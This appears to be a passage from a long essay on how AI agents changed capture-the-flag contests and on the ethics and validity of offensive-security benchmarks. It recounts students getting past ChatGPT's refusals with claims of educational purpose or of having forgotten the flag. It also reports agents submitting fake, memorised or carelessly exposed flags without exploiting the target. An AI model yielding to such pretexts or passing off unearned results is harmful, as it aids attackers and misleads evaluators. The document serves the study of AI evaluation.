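CTFs also give players little practice in ethical judgment, because the rules settle most ethical questions for them. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by Include Security, a company that tests clients' systems, points out that the worst penalty for breaking the rules of a CTF is probably disqualification, whereas a professional who strays outside the agreed scope can cause a disaster. None of the studies of learning above measured how students behaved afterwards.

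Schoenherr and colleagues want ethical challenges to expose players to some of the pressures that lead professionals to act unethically. A team might start by defending a network and then receive requests from a superior that edge towards breaking into someone else's. The organisers could add time pressure, or let members agree too quickly on what is acceptable out of loyalty to the team. The players would discuss all this in the debriefing. Schoenherr and colleagues also suggest a second currency alongside the usual points. In the Night Bakery, for instance, a player might earn points for opening order number 1 and lose standing for going on to read other customers' orders.

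Such a design would make players notice ethical choices that an ordinary CTF hides. But players can game any score, and one who leaves the other orders alone because reading them loses points may have learned only how the scoring works. The debriefing is more promising because players have to give reasons, but even good reasons are weak evidence of what they will do when they aren't being scored. For now, CTFs are better described as a setting where attacking is allowed than as a way to teach ethical conduct.

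### What AI agents did to the scoreboard

For years, Carnegie Mellon's picoCTF separated strong teams from weak ones, but in 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge and tied. The top team had finished 5,150 points ahead of the fiftieth in 2021 and 1,500 points ahead in 2025. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a review of six years of the contest by its organisers, reports that the median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Nearly half of the active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years.

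The organisers cannot see what software the players use at home, so they inferred that AI was the main explanation by ruling out others. They judged that the challenges were no easier than before. Leaked answers would have produced a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, but the fast solutions came at the start of the competition and from the top teams.

Kearns and colleagues' remaining, weaker argument is that if 2026 had simply attracted more talented people, everyone should have improved, yet returning players did worse than before. Among players who returned for a second contest before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group relied on AI and did not build their own skills. These figures are poor evidence that AI stopped anyone from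 learning, because a percentile compares a player with everyone else, and a returning player could learn a great deal and still fall in rank if newcomers had better tools. The 84% also comes from a single pair of years, 2021 and 2022, and the 2022 contest had an expanded track for beginners. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the rising standard of the field explains part of the drop, and that the later group was probably less specialised.

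The broader conclusion that AI transformed the results is much better supported, because players at other contests saw it happen. An Include Security tester came fifth playing alone at the BSidesSF contest in 2025 and returned in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Code, a $100-a-month subscription and a one-line prompt for each challenge. The agent solved almost everything, but the tester still finished outside the top ten. The teams in the top ten had automated the whole process with software that detected new challenges, started several agents on each and submitted the flags. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, whereas in 2025 only the winner had come close. The tester guessed that they would have finished about 75th without AI. Harder contests such as DEF CON's still had many challenges that agents could not solve alone.

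### NeuroGrid and the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

In November 2025, Hack The Box compared human-only teams with teams using AI agents at a contest called NeuroGrid. Both groups had 72 hours to attempt the same 36 challenges, and people supervised the agents. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, Hack The Box's report for security managers, covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge.

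Its headline figure is that AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. To calculate this, the company divided the share of AI-assisted teams that solved each challenge by the share of human teams that did, then averaged the ratios. A challenge solved by 4% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human teams adds a ratio of 4, and counts as much in the average as one that half the teams solved. The figure also includes teams that solved nothing, and these made up 517 of the 958 human teams but only 33 of the 120 AI-assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

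| Teams compared | AI-assisted solve rate relative to human | AI-assisted speed relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Among better teams, AI-assisted teams have a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger one in speed. The solving advantage shrinks partly because of arithmetic. If half of the best human teams solve a challenge, AI-assisted teams can't solve it at more than twice that rate. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Three challenges were not solved by any AI-assisted team. The human winners' result is a real achievement, but they were the best of 958 teams, while the top AI-assisted team was the best of 120.

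The results for speed are less clear among weaker teams. Hack The Box reports that the median AI-assisted team was 43% faster, counting all teams that solved at least one challenge. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, Help Net Security's summary of the same event, reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. SecurityBrief UK reports that the lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. A few very long runs could explain the difference, since they would raise the average without changing the median.

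Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a controlled comparison, but it didn't assign teams to the two groups at random. Teams that brought AI agents may already have been more skilled or determined. The company also sells training for both people and AI agents, so it would benefit financially if readers followed its advice to invest in both.

Hack The Box was more cautious about its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for businesses' security teams. Its *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 accounts that teams had designated for AI agents, of which 46 were active. They made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had such an account, and *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) observes that the people using agents were those who least needed help. Hack The Box states that this association does not prove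 that agents caused the better results. The count would also miss a player who gave a challenge to a chatbot and submitted the flag by hand.

Two teams completed the whole contest in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The median solution arrived 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Hack The Box names AI as a leading cause but says its effect cannot be separated in the data from changes in the challenges, the entrants and their preparation. Most of the fall in the median time came between 2024 and 2025, before the 2026 jump at picoCTF and BSidesSF, which is another reason not to attribute all of it to agents.

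### Bans, honour systems and new tasks

Organisers disagree about what to do, partly because they can't see what happens on a player's computer. Some have created separate scoreboards and trusted players to report their AI use honestly. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they were using little AI and ranked them separately, without prizes that might tempt anyone to lie. Several players praised the idea on CTFtime. UMassCTF (2026) created an "Old Fashioned" division on similar terms. Players in that division may ask a chatbot questions or have it help with a script, which the organisers encourage as a way to learn, but they may not have an agent solve a challenge on its own.

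RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, let players ask an AI model to explain a technique but banned them from showing it the challenge files. *ritsec 2026* (2026), written by the organiser in charge of the challenges, describes how the club tried to enforce the ban. Several puzzles were designed to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time, so the organisers looked more closely at any team that solved one very quickly. Players also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so they could not explain suspicious timing by saying they had saved up their flags.

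The organisers then asked suspected teams to explain their solutions. Honest players answered enthusiastically and had opinions about the puzzle, while many others sent polished text that an AI model had obviously written. The clearest sign of AI use was a plausible but invented flag, which a model may produce when it cannot solve a challenge and a careless player may submit without checking. These invented flags led to most of the disqualifications.

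RITSEC disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, and checked only those near the top. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams on CTFtime, 36 took part and 28 of those were disqualified. About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded, though the organisers were judging their own decisions. Some players had lied to their teammates about using AI, and others had not read the rules.

The organiser also believes that staff of the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai ran banned teams to test their models. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards to prevent a repeat. RITSEC had invited people to attack its systems under certain conditions, and entering an AI model broke those conditions even though no outside system was at risk.

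A ban on AI is easier to enforce when the players are in the room. LakeCTF banned generative AI from its 2026 final, an eight-hour contest between ten teams at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. EPFL (2026) quotes players who enjoyed playing as they used to, and organisers who had not expected the ban to be so popular. The report is publicity for EPFL's own event, but the winners and several of the losers said they liked the ban. The organisers also set some physical tasks that a chatbot could not do, such as retrieving a plastic duck from a paddling pool with a piece of string.

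Others have looked for puzzles that are hard for agents. Anti-Slop CTF, listed on CTFtime (2026), promised challenges that would reward human intuition and resist automation. The players Include Security consulted said the most obvious candidates require guesswork, which people seldom enjoy. Puzzles about poorly documented software work better, but their designers have to predict what the next model will be able to do.

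Some organisers have made AI part of the exercise. The 2026 iCTF included "agentic challenges" for school and university students (ACTION, *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026*, 2026). Players write an agent in a language called Agentish and send it to the organisers' server to solve the task (iCTF slides, 2026). Students have to think about how the agent should proceed, which takes more effort than pasting a puzzle into a chatbot.

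Among these competitions, New York University's CSAW has changed what earns points the most. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly CSAW contest in which teams must use language models, either step by step or as autonomous agents. Solving challenges counted for half of the score in 2024 and 30% in 2025, while the share for creative prompting and agent design rose from 30% to 50%. The remaining 20% was for a presentation. Teams hand in their conversations or the agent's record of actions, and a correct flag earns nothing without the steps that led to it. Marking the work as well as the result addresses the copying problem from Singapore, but loses much of the convenience of automatic scoring. The contest also tests a somewhat different skill, since a student can direct an agent well through an attack they could not carry out alone.

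### Do contests still train beginners?

An Australian player who had competed in leading teams since 2021 argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that beginners used to be able to climb the scoreboard as they improved, and that AI has ended this. In the player's account, beginners now see automated teams above them and feel pushed to use AI before they have the instincts it replaces. The player still thinks the puzzles are useful, and directs beginners to practice platforms such as Hack The Box and picoCTF's year-round collection, where nobody gains much by cheating.

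Several organisers share the concern. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* argues that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers solve a challenge with a single prompt. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, in which the security company OtterSec offers to sponsor ideas for rescuing the contests, says their value comes from quickly trying, failing and reading how someone else succeeded. If an agent solves the challenge at once, the player doesn't fail and so has no reason to read someone else's solution.

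Other players are more relaxed about AI. *CTFs and AI* reports that only about 20% of respondents to a feedback form from the 2026 Ph0wn contest had a problem with it. Another 30% said they wanted to learn, so they picked a few challenges and took their time over them, with or without AI. The form reached people who had come to the contest, so it excludes those who had already given up, and it doesn't separate beginners from veterans.

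Part of this disagreement is about what contests are for. Students who work through a puzzle still learn as much from it as they did in 2021, and a chatbot that explains an unfamiliar term may help them. But AI has damaged the ranking, which gave players a reason to work through the puzzle and let them see that they were improving. The pessimists are right if most beginners needed the ranking to keep going. If curiosity or a course grade is enough to motivate them, a practice platform may teach them as well as a contest.

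Beginners may also mistake an agent's ability for their own. Hack The Box warns of a "productivity illusion", in which junior staff with AI complete more tasks but cannot check the results or direct the agent when it goes wrong. On NeuroGrid's easiest challenges, AI-assisted teams had a solve rate of 42.6%, compared with 19.1% for human teams. The company fears that employers will automate the simple tasks that juniors used to learn from, and later have too few experts. The warning is sensible, but the contest recorded only solutions, and nobody tested what the junior players understood.

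picoCTF has some examples of the problem, though only anecdotes. In 2026 some players' agents searched the web, found pages that offered fake flags and submitted them without any check. The players then wrote to the organisers to protest that they had not meant to cheat, or to ask them to have the pages removed. They did not know where their own answers had come from. Kearns and colleagues also cite research by Bastani and colleagues on school mathematics, which found that doing better with AI help does not reliably lead to doing better without it. Nobody has yet reported a similar experiment with CTFs, in which some beginners practise with an agent and others without, and both groups then take the same test unaided.

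Carnegie Mellon is keeping the worldwide contest as a way to attract beginners while giving its rankings less weight. It is developing challenges that require an explanation as well as a flag. It is also developing contests for single classrooms, where students can agree on rules about AI and see how their classmates work. A new course on AI security, still being built, will teach students to set limits for an agent and notice when it has failed. Kearns and colleagues say it remains an empirical question whether students who start with AI's answers will go on to understand them.

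## How did the case for teaching become a case for testing AI attackers?

A student who directs an agent through a CTF may still learn from it, but a benchmark involves only an agent, a set of challenges and a program that counts the flags. Even so, when one major benchmark raised worries about misuse, its builders responded by pointing to the value of CTFs in education.

### One sentence about education

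Shao and colleagues included a short ethics passage in their paper on NYU CTF Bench. They wrote that CTF challenges "remain rooted in cyber-attack scenarios", which made ethics a critical consideration. They listed possible misuses of language models, such as writing malware or manipulating victims, and added that the law was struggling to keep up. They warned that attackers could use the models to launch sophisticated attacks, then wrote, "However, the benefit of CTFs in cybersecurity education is well-accepted."

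This is an odd reply to the warning. Solving puzzles may well benefit students, but that does nothing to stop a criminal from using an AI model against a real company, and Shao and colleagues did not explain the connection. Their introduction does give practical reasons for choosing CTFs, chiefly that the tasks require several steps of reasoning and that a program can check the answers. They brought up education only when they discussed ethics.

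They cited two works in support. In *Using capture-the-flag to enhance the effectiveness of cybersecurity education*, Leune and Petrilli (2017) surveyed undergraduates in a security class before and after a CTF. They concluded that such exercises make students more engaged, skilled and confident, though a survey is a reasonable measure of confidence and a weaker one of skill.

The other work, *Capture the Flag as Cyber Security Introduction* (McDaniel, Talvi and Hay, 2016), concerns younger beginners. According to *Advantages and challenges of using capture-the-flag games in cyber security education* (Holmi, 2020), a bachelor's thesis that reviews 16 sources, McDaniel and colleagues observed middle- and high-school students, some of whom did not know how to use browser tabs. After two years, they judged the CTF a very effective way to teach the basics and found that it led students to study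 techniques by themselves.

Both works support Shao and colleagues' literal claim that teachers accept the benefit. They are weaker evidence of its size, and better evidence was available. Holmi describes a 2010 experiment by Mink and Greifeneder in which students from an attack-based course tended to find more vulnerabilities in a test than those from a defence-based one. In a 2005 comparison, students who practised through online security games got significantly better grades than those in traditional laboratory sessions. Such comparisons are rare, however. Holmi also cites a review of 34 papers on security competitions, most of which had collected no empirical data.

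The two works offer little on the warning. They are about human learners and were written years before anyone tested a language model on a CTF. Holmi found that many authors worried about the ethics of teaching attack methods but that none had studied the effects quantitatively. This finding is mistaken, because Holmi overlooked Trabelsi's surveys of students who repeated laboratory attacks outside the lab.

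Other researchers nevertheless treated the sentence as settled. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) quotes it as an example of "common knowledge about CTF ethical usage". This goes further than the original, since an exercise can benefit students without being ethical in every other use. Happe and Cito also credit the sentence to an earlier NYU paper, and the citation numbers in their quotation point to two different works in their own reference list, both about CTF platforms. The claim evidently persuaded people regardless of which studies supported it, as one would expect of a claim that rests on custom.

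### How the student dropped out

The earlier paper shows how closely teaching and testing were once linked at New York University. In *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024) call education the main purpose of CTF competitions. For their study, teams of one to three students tried to get a language model to solve 26 challenges at the university's CSAW event in November 2023. The students could give the model hints but were not supposed to rely entirely on their own knowledge, and they had to hand in the conversation and present their results. The best of the eight teams solved 12 challenges.

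The researchers then ran models on the same challenges without contestants. In some of these tests they checked the models' written explanations as well as their answers, because a human reader can learn from correct steps even if the code fails. The fully automated version could not judge explanations, so it checked only for the flag or for code that produced it. GPT-4 solved 12 of the 26 challenges in the automated version, which would have put it 135th among the 1,176 teams in the qualifying round of the ordinary contest. NYU CTF Bench, released a few months later, kept the automatic scoring, expanded the set to 200 challenges, and involved no human learners.

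In the 2023 contest, ChatGPT sometimes refused to help on ethical grounds, and students got round this by telling it that they were solving the challenge for educational purposes. One team began most of its prompts by claiming to be a student in a secure laboratory with complete authorisation. When the researchers ran their own experiments in January 2024, they found ChatGPT's refusals harder to get round, but it complied when they claimed to have created the challenge and forgotten the flag. The students in the contest really were students, but ChatGPT had no way to verify this, and a criminal could have made the same claim.

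This makes it hard to accept the end of the ethics passage in NYU CTF Bench, where Shao and colleagues take the lack of refusals in the later experiments to indicate that current models "understand the educational context of CTFs". But their default prompt casts the model as a professional and does not mention education. A model that would help anyone attack anything would not have refused either. Two of the five models solved no challenges, so their results are poor evidence of understanding.

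Zhang and colleagues reworded their Cybench prompt to make clear that the task was ethical, but two of Anthropic's Claude models still refused in some runs. Whether a model refuses depends on its training and the wording of the prompt, and doesn't show whether the test is justified.

### How fifteen projects defended themselves

Happe and Cito studied how researchers who build AI attackers justify doing so. They started from two early projects, one of them their own, and looked for later papers that cited either. They ended with 16 papers describing 15 prototypes, including Cybench and the NYU work. Both read the papers and separately labelled the statements about ethics, then compared their labels.

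| What the papers contained | Prototypes, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Some mention of ethics | 13 (87%) |
| Released code or other materials | 10 (67%) |
| The argument that defenders must prepare for AI attackers | 9 (60%) |
| A description of the sandbox | 8 (53%) |
| The argument that the prototype is too weak to do much harm | 3 (20%) |
| Advice on detecting such attacks or repairing the flaws | 3 (20%) |
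| A mention of an ethics board | 1 (7%) |

The usual motive was the high cost of penetration tests. A system that could run them automatically would let more organisations find their own flaws. A few papers gave other reasons for publishing. Two presented their work as continuing existing research or tools, two said attackers were already using language models, and two appealed to transparency. Three recommended monitoring what the models do, and three discussed regulation.

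The count of 13 out of 15 includes papers that mention ethics only briefly. One dealt with the two uses of security tools in a single sentence about its experimental set-up. Happe and Cito also found ethics sections that did not fit the results. Singer and colleagues reported that models using their toolkit fully succeeded in attacking 5 of 10 simulated networks and partly succeeded in 9, yet in their ethics section they played down the potential harm because the toolkit contained only five exploits.

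The single mention of an ethics board may be less worrying than it looks. Universities created these boards mainly to protect people who take part in research, so a study of models and containers may not need their review. But without that review, the only people known to have weighed the risks to outsiders in most of these projects were the researchers who wanted to publish.

All 15 prototypes ran in some form of sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine, although only about half of the papers described it. Happe and Cito say these sandboxes typically protect the researchers' own infrastructure, and not necessarily other people. One container can do both, but a container that stops an agent from deleting the researcher's files may still let it send traffic to the internet. Calgary's virus laboratory had no external network connection because its designers wanted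 to protect outsiders.

Happe and Cito are not neutral, since three of the papers they reviewed are their own and they favour releasing attack tools openly. Their figures describe what researchers wrote, so a team may have taken precautions it never mentioned. Still, the review shows that most projects depended little on education, which it records, together with training, as a motive for only three of the prototypes. The NYU project is not among them, and for that project the review's table records none of the listed arguments for publication.

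### The separate case for Cybench

Zhang and colleagues defended their decision to publish Cybench more fully. They conceded that both the benchmark and the agent they had built for it were dual use. Criminals might use the agent to attack real systems, and publication might speed up the development of stronger agents. But they argued that the benefits outweighed these risks.

To argue that the agent can help defenders, Zhang and colleagues compare it to automated penetration-testing tools such as Metasploit. Anyone can download Metasploit, including criminals, and security professionals accept this because it helps them find flaws before an attacker does. They also cite a 2013 survey in which practitioners saw both benefits and harms in such tools, and the lawyer Tiffany Rad's argument that restrictions mostly hurt people who obey them, since criminals can buy equivalent tools on black markets.

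The comparison with Metasploit was fair for the Cybench agents of 2024, none of which solved more than 20% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each. Zhang and colleagues undermined it as a lasting defence when they warned that AI agents might soon "substantially outclass" older tools and do harm on a greater scale. As agents approach that point, we can learn less about them from the record of older tools. A person running Metasploit also has to choose the target and the attack, while an agent can make many of those choices alone.

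Zhang and colleagues also argued that their release would add little risk because others had already published similar agents and benchmarks, including NYU CTF Bench. This may be true of any one release, but each publication makes the next easier to defend, and many small additions to risk can add up to a large one. How much a published benchmark helps attackers is a separate, empirical question.

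Their remaining arguments are about what governments and other researchers needed to know. Governments were considering how to regulate AI but often lacked systematic information about what it could do. Other researchers could not check or build on results without the code and data. OpenAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute had both tested models on CTF tasks but had not published their task sets, so outsiders could not readily repeat the tests.

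Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues call CTFs well-established tools to "teach and measure" skills, but their ethics statement relies entirely on the benefits of measuring and sharing, not on whether CTFs are good for students. The argument from education concerns the exercise itself, so it would make attacking a practice system acceptable even if nobody published the result. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other, for example by thinking that an AI agent may attack a container but that its makers should not release the agent. Fang and colleagues, whose work is in Happe and Cito's sample, took roughly this position when they described their methods but withheld the detailed steps.

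### The argument step by step

The acceptance of CTFs in teaching supports testing AI only if something like the following argument works. Shao and colleagues did not state this argument, and they may have meant their one sentence only as reassurance.

1. Teachers may set CTF challenges for students, even though some students could misuse the skills.
2. This is acceptable because the students attack under conditions that protect other people, and because the skills serve defence.
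3. An AI agent that attempts the same challenges in a benchmark does so under the same conditions and for the same purpose.
4. If a new activity shares everything that makes an accepted one acceptable, and brings no new harm, it is acceptable too.
5. Researchers may therefore test AI agents on CTF challenges.

Premise 1 is fairly secure, though Trabelsi's data on what students do afterwards give reason for some reservation. Premise 2 relies on the conditions that Calgary, picoCTF and others put in place. If it said instead that CTFs are acceptable because students benefit from them, as the NYU sentence suggests, the argument would fail, because a benchmark has no students. Premise 4 is hard to dispute in the abstract. Premise 3, the claim that the agent attacks under the same conditions, is the hardest to establish, and each condition has to be checked separately.

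The argument from consent applies almost as well to AI attackers as to students. Owens, Fulton and colleagues describe picoCTF's challenges as designed to be hackable and as "a safe and legal way" to explore security. This remains true when the attacker is a program. The people running a benchmark own the containers, so they can agree to the attack just as a contest's organisers can, although their consent does not extend to every machine that the containers can reach. Some other tests of AI attackers have a weaker claim to consent. Fang and colleagues tried an agent on 50 real websites, found one vulnerability and could not reach the site's creator to report it, which led Happe and Cito to ask how the researchers had obtained approval for the test.

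The targets are also still invented when the attacker is an AI agent. The Night Bakery has no customers, whether a student or an agent opens order number 1. Some challenges, however, contain flaws found in real software. One of the NYU tasks, Smug Dino, uses a published vulnerability in the NGINX web server, and Zhang and colleagues included tasks of this kind because they are closer to professional work. These tasks expose nobody's data during the test, but the technique an agent uses may also work outside it, as it may for a student who solves the same puzzle.

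A test that reuses a classroom puzzle is isolated only if its builders configure the network that way. Isolation matters more when an agent is solving the puzzle, because it may issue commands for hours with nobody watching. In earlier experiments by Shao and colleagues, some models tried to connect to the wrong server or wrote code containing a made-up host name or port number. Connection errors of all kinds made up under 2% of GPT-4's failures and almost 9% of those of Mixtral, an open-weight model. Unless the network is sealed, a made-up address may belong to somebody, and in 2026 agents under test did reach real systems.

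The condition of an understood scope is harder to meet. A student who reads that the scoring server is off limits can be expected to know what that is, why the organisers want it left alone, and whom to ask if in doubt. Students still break such rules. Holmi cites contests in which players attacked the competition website, and one in which they removed programs that the organisers needed for scoring. An agent, however, may not be given any such rules. The default prompt for NYU CTF Bench allows the model to execute any commands it needs and sets no limits on what it may attack. The prompt for one Cybench task includes an instruction to use a particular address exactly. This identifies the target and how to reach it, but does not put anything else off limits.

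A benchmark's builders could easily add a paragraph of rules, but they would need a separate test to find out whether the agent follows them. Capturing the flag shows only that the agent reached its goal. An agent that captured it by attacking the scoring system would get the same point.

When an AI model replaces the student as attacker, responsibility for the attacker's conduct shifts entirely to the people who run the test. Calgary could trace misuse to two students who had signed an agreement, and a contest can disqualify a team. Holmi describes a course by Mirkovic and Peterson in which students had to see slides on ethics and pass a quiz before they could take part. These measures have little effect on a model, which has no career to lose and cannot get a criminal record.

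Researchers testing AI attackers have one advantage over teachers. The NYU software records every prompt, response and command, so they can reconstruct what an agent did in more detail than a laboratory camera could provide. But they can use the log to explain damage only after it has happened. Happe and Cito note that one of the two earliest projects in their sample kept a person in the loop to correct errors and the other discussed doing so for safety, while later papers did not explicitly mention it. They assume that agents must work alone for benchmarks to be comparable, and that people would supervise them in real use. So nobody approves the agent's commands during testing, when safeguards are often switched off.

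Defensive purpose changes meaning more than the other conditions. A course is supposed to turn the student into a defender. A benchmark run does not do this for the agent, so any defensive purpose belongs to the people who read the result. Nine of the 15 projects in Happe and Cito's review argued that defenders must prepare. This aim is plausible, but it is met only if a defender acts differently after reading the paper, and an attacker could do so too.

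Premise 3 is therefore true of the target but only sometimes true of the rest. The puzzle already includes consent and invented targets, but the builders have to provide isolation and scope again for each benchmark. The tester, rather than the player, must now be answerable and have a defensive purpose.

### A learner that can be copied

Even a benchmark that met every condition would have to satisfy premise 4, which also requires that the new activity bring no new harm. Teachers could tolerate the risk of an occasional bad student partly because one student can do only limited harm. If a university trains 30 people to attack, each of them has limited time, some fear of the police and perhaps a conscience. A model with the same skill can run as thousands of copies, for people its developer has never met.

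This does not make every test dangerous. An ordinary evaluation does not alter the model, so the model is as capable afterwards as it was before. Unlike a student in a class, the agent in a benchmark is not a learner. This difference helps the testers' case, because they are measuring skill without teaching it.

The difference matters when developers use the same challenges for training. Shao and colleagues suggested that a model could attempt the tasks repeatedly, using each captured flag as a signal for improvement. Developers have since trained agents on CTF challenges, as with CTF-Dojo. Training, like teaching, involves a learner, and whatever the model learns goes to everyone who obtains it. Those users may include defenders, who can also run thousands of copies. But the developer can't rely on a teacher's judgement that most of the class can be trusted, because the developer is not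 selecting a class of students.

Without human learners, a benchmark also lacks the educational benefit used to justify hacking contests. Conti and colleagues judged that the learning from these contests far outweighed the risks. An automatic run on 200 challenges can be justified only by what researchers learn from it. Shao and colleagues' 2023 contest could be justified on both grounds, since students took part and researchers studied the results.

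Those findings come as a capability score, which differs from a student's mark even when it is calculated the same way. The student, the teacher and a future employer all welcome a good mark. When researchers publish only an AI attacker's high score, they give the same information to a developer's safety team, which may delay the release because of it, and to a criminal, who may choose that model because of it.

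### Measurement as its own justification

The best way to defend AI testing is to drop the analogy with teaching. The people who decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards should know beforehand whether it can break into computers. Asking it to attack a practice system is a much safer way to find out than waiting for its users to attack real ones. This justification holds whether or not CTFs are useful for teaching.

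Zhang and colleagues reasoned similarly, wanting model providers and policymakers to have evidence about what agents could do. Developers do use the results, as in the safety assessment of Code World Model, the open-weight coding model tested on Cybench. The need for such evidence is especially clear with open weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

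On this view, a test still needs the classroom conditions of consent, invented targets and isolation, but they are there to keep the test from causing the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, not to give it a purpose. This view also gives a developer a reason to switch off a model's safeguards during a test, which would be perverse in a lesson on responsible conduct. If the model refuses every challenge, the developer still doesn't know what would happen if someone got around the refusals, as the students at CSAW did with one sentence about education.

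The reply covers less than researchers may want it to. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models and Shao and colleagues tested five, but companies had already released all of them, so the scores came too late to affect those releases. The scores could still inform regulators or later decisions, and independent tests are a useful check on developers who would otherwise assess their own models. But this benefit is less direct than preventing a dangerous release, and it depends on someone with the power to act taking notice. A test whose result could not change anyone's decision would need another defence, such as scientific interest, which justifies less risk.

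The need to know what a model can do is a reason to run the challenges in a sealed environment and give the score to decision-makers. Publishing the agent and its tools requires further arguments, which Zhang and colleagues rightly offered. The need to know justifies training a model to capture more flags only if the aim is to find out how far an attacker could push that model and the developer keeps the improved version locked away.

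## What does a captured flag show about an AI agent's skill?

How much a capture-the-flag test can show about an AI attacker's abilities depends largely on how reliable a captured flag is as evidence of skill. The scoring program can confirm that an agent submitted the right string, but not how the agent got it.

### Routes to a matching flag

An agent could get the Night Bakery's flag without finding the flaw in the shop. If the model's training data included a write-up of the challenge, the model may have memorized the flag. An agent with internet access could find the write-up during the test. The builders might have left the real flag in the copy of the source code they gave the agent. Or the agent could recover the words "ask whose order" and guess the rest.

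A captured flag is good evidence of skill only if agents without the skill would rarely capture it. Suppose, for illustration, that agents able to exploit this kind of flaw capture the flag in 90% of runs, and agents unable to do so capture it in 3%. Skilled agents are then 30 times as likely to capture it. If a write-up of the solution is circulating and raises the unskilled agents' rate to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the flag is very weak evidence. Nobody knows the real rates for a given challenge, so researchers have to look at what the agent did.

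### What the agents did before the flag appeared

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*. Their auditing system, CTF-ABACUS, released in August 2026, uses an agent's trace, which records its commands and the output it received. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Each model tried nearly every challenge once, making 1,435 attempts in total.

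CTF-ABACUS puts the agent's commands in order and assigns each to a stage of a penetration test, such as gathering information, analysing weaknesses or exploiting them. It then looks for the first step that actually exploits the target and the first appearance of the flag. A solve counts as a verified exploit only if the flag came from the target after such a step. The agent gets no credit for a flag that came from the target without an earlier exploit, or from an outside source. When a flag first appears in the model's reasoning, a person decides where it came from.

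A program can find the flag's first appearance, but deciding whether an earlier step was a real exploit takes judgement. Milner and colleagues used two language models from different companies to judge this, so that neither could favour related models unnoticed. Security researchers then judged 92 of the runs again without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verified exploits and 86.7% of the cases in which the flag had appeared without one, so the models were somewhat less reliable when they found no exploit.

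Between 62% and 87% of the recovered flags came from verified exploits, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the median result for the six models.

| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered the flag | Recovered flags with a verified exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box set | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

CTFTiny, which has the highest share of verified exploits, is a small collection made by several of the researchers who did the audit. That overlap is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, though the researchers may also have packaged their own challenges more carefully.

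Across all four benchmarks, the agents recovered 1,056 flags, of which 72.9% followed an observed exploit. The human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out another 10.9% in its reasoning without running an attack. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The agent found most of these (151) lying exposed. Another 17 came from recall or outside sources, and the reviewers identified one lucky guess.

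Careless packaging therefore did more damage than memorization, at least as far as traces can reveal. In one cryptography challenge, all six models read the flag without carrying out the intended attack. But only five challenges exposed the flag to every model. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% had a mix of verified and unverified solves, so builders cannot fix the problem just by removing a few bad challenges.

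In one InterCode-CTF run, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program and read its help text. The download failed repeatedly because the agent could not find the server. The agent searched locally and found only empty files. It then described the challenge as well known and produced the correct flag, which an ordinary scoring program would have recorded as a success.

Counting only flags that follow an observed exploit can change which agent ranks higher. If an agent recovers 80 flags from 100 challenges and 64% of them follow an observed exploit, its verified score is 80 × 0.64, or about 51. A second agent might recover only 62 flags, but if 87% of them follow an observed exploit, its verified score is about 54, slightly higher than the first agent's.

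The real models' scores also fell, though less sharply. Each lost between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points, and the overall solve rate fell from about 76% to 55%. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. It was 0.88 on Cybench but −0.06 on the Hack The Box set, where the two rankings were unrelated. These correlations are rough because, with only six models, a few flags can reorder those with nearly equal scores. There is firmer evidence that the size of the correction depended far more on the benchmark than on the model.

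The strict rule is too harsh in some cases. A person who decodes a simple cipher in their head has the skill that the puzzle tests, and so does a model that decodes it without running code. If such answers count, the supported share rises from 72.9% to 83.8%. In a beginners' puzzle, searching a file for readable text may be the intended solution, which makes an exploit hard to distinguish from an exposed flag. Milner and colleagues accept that even human reviewers cannot always settle these cases.

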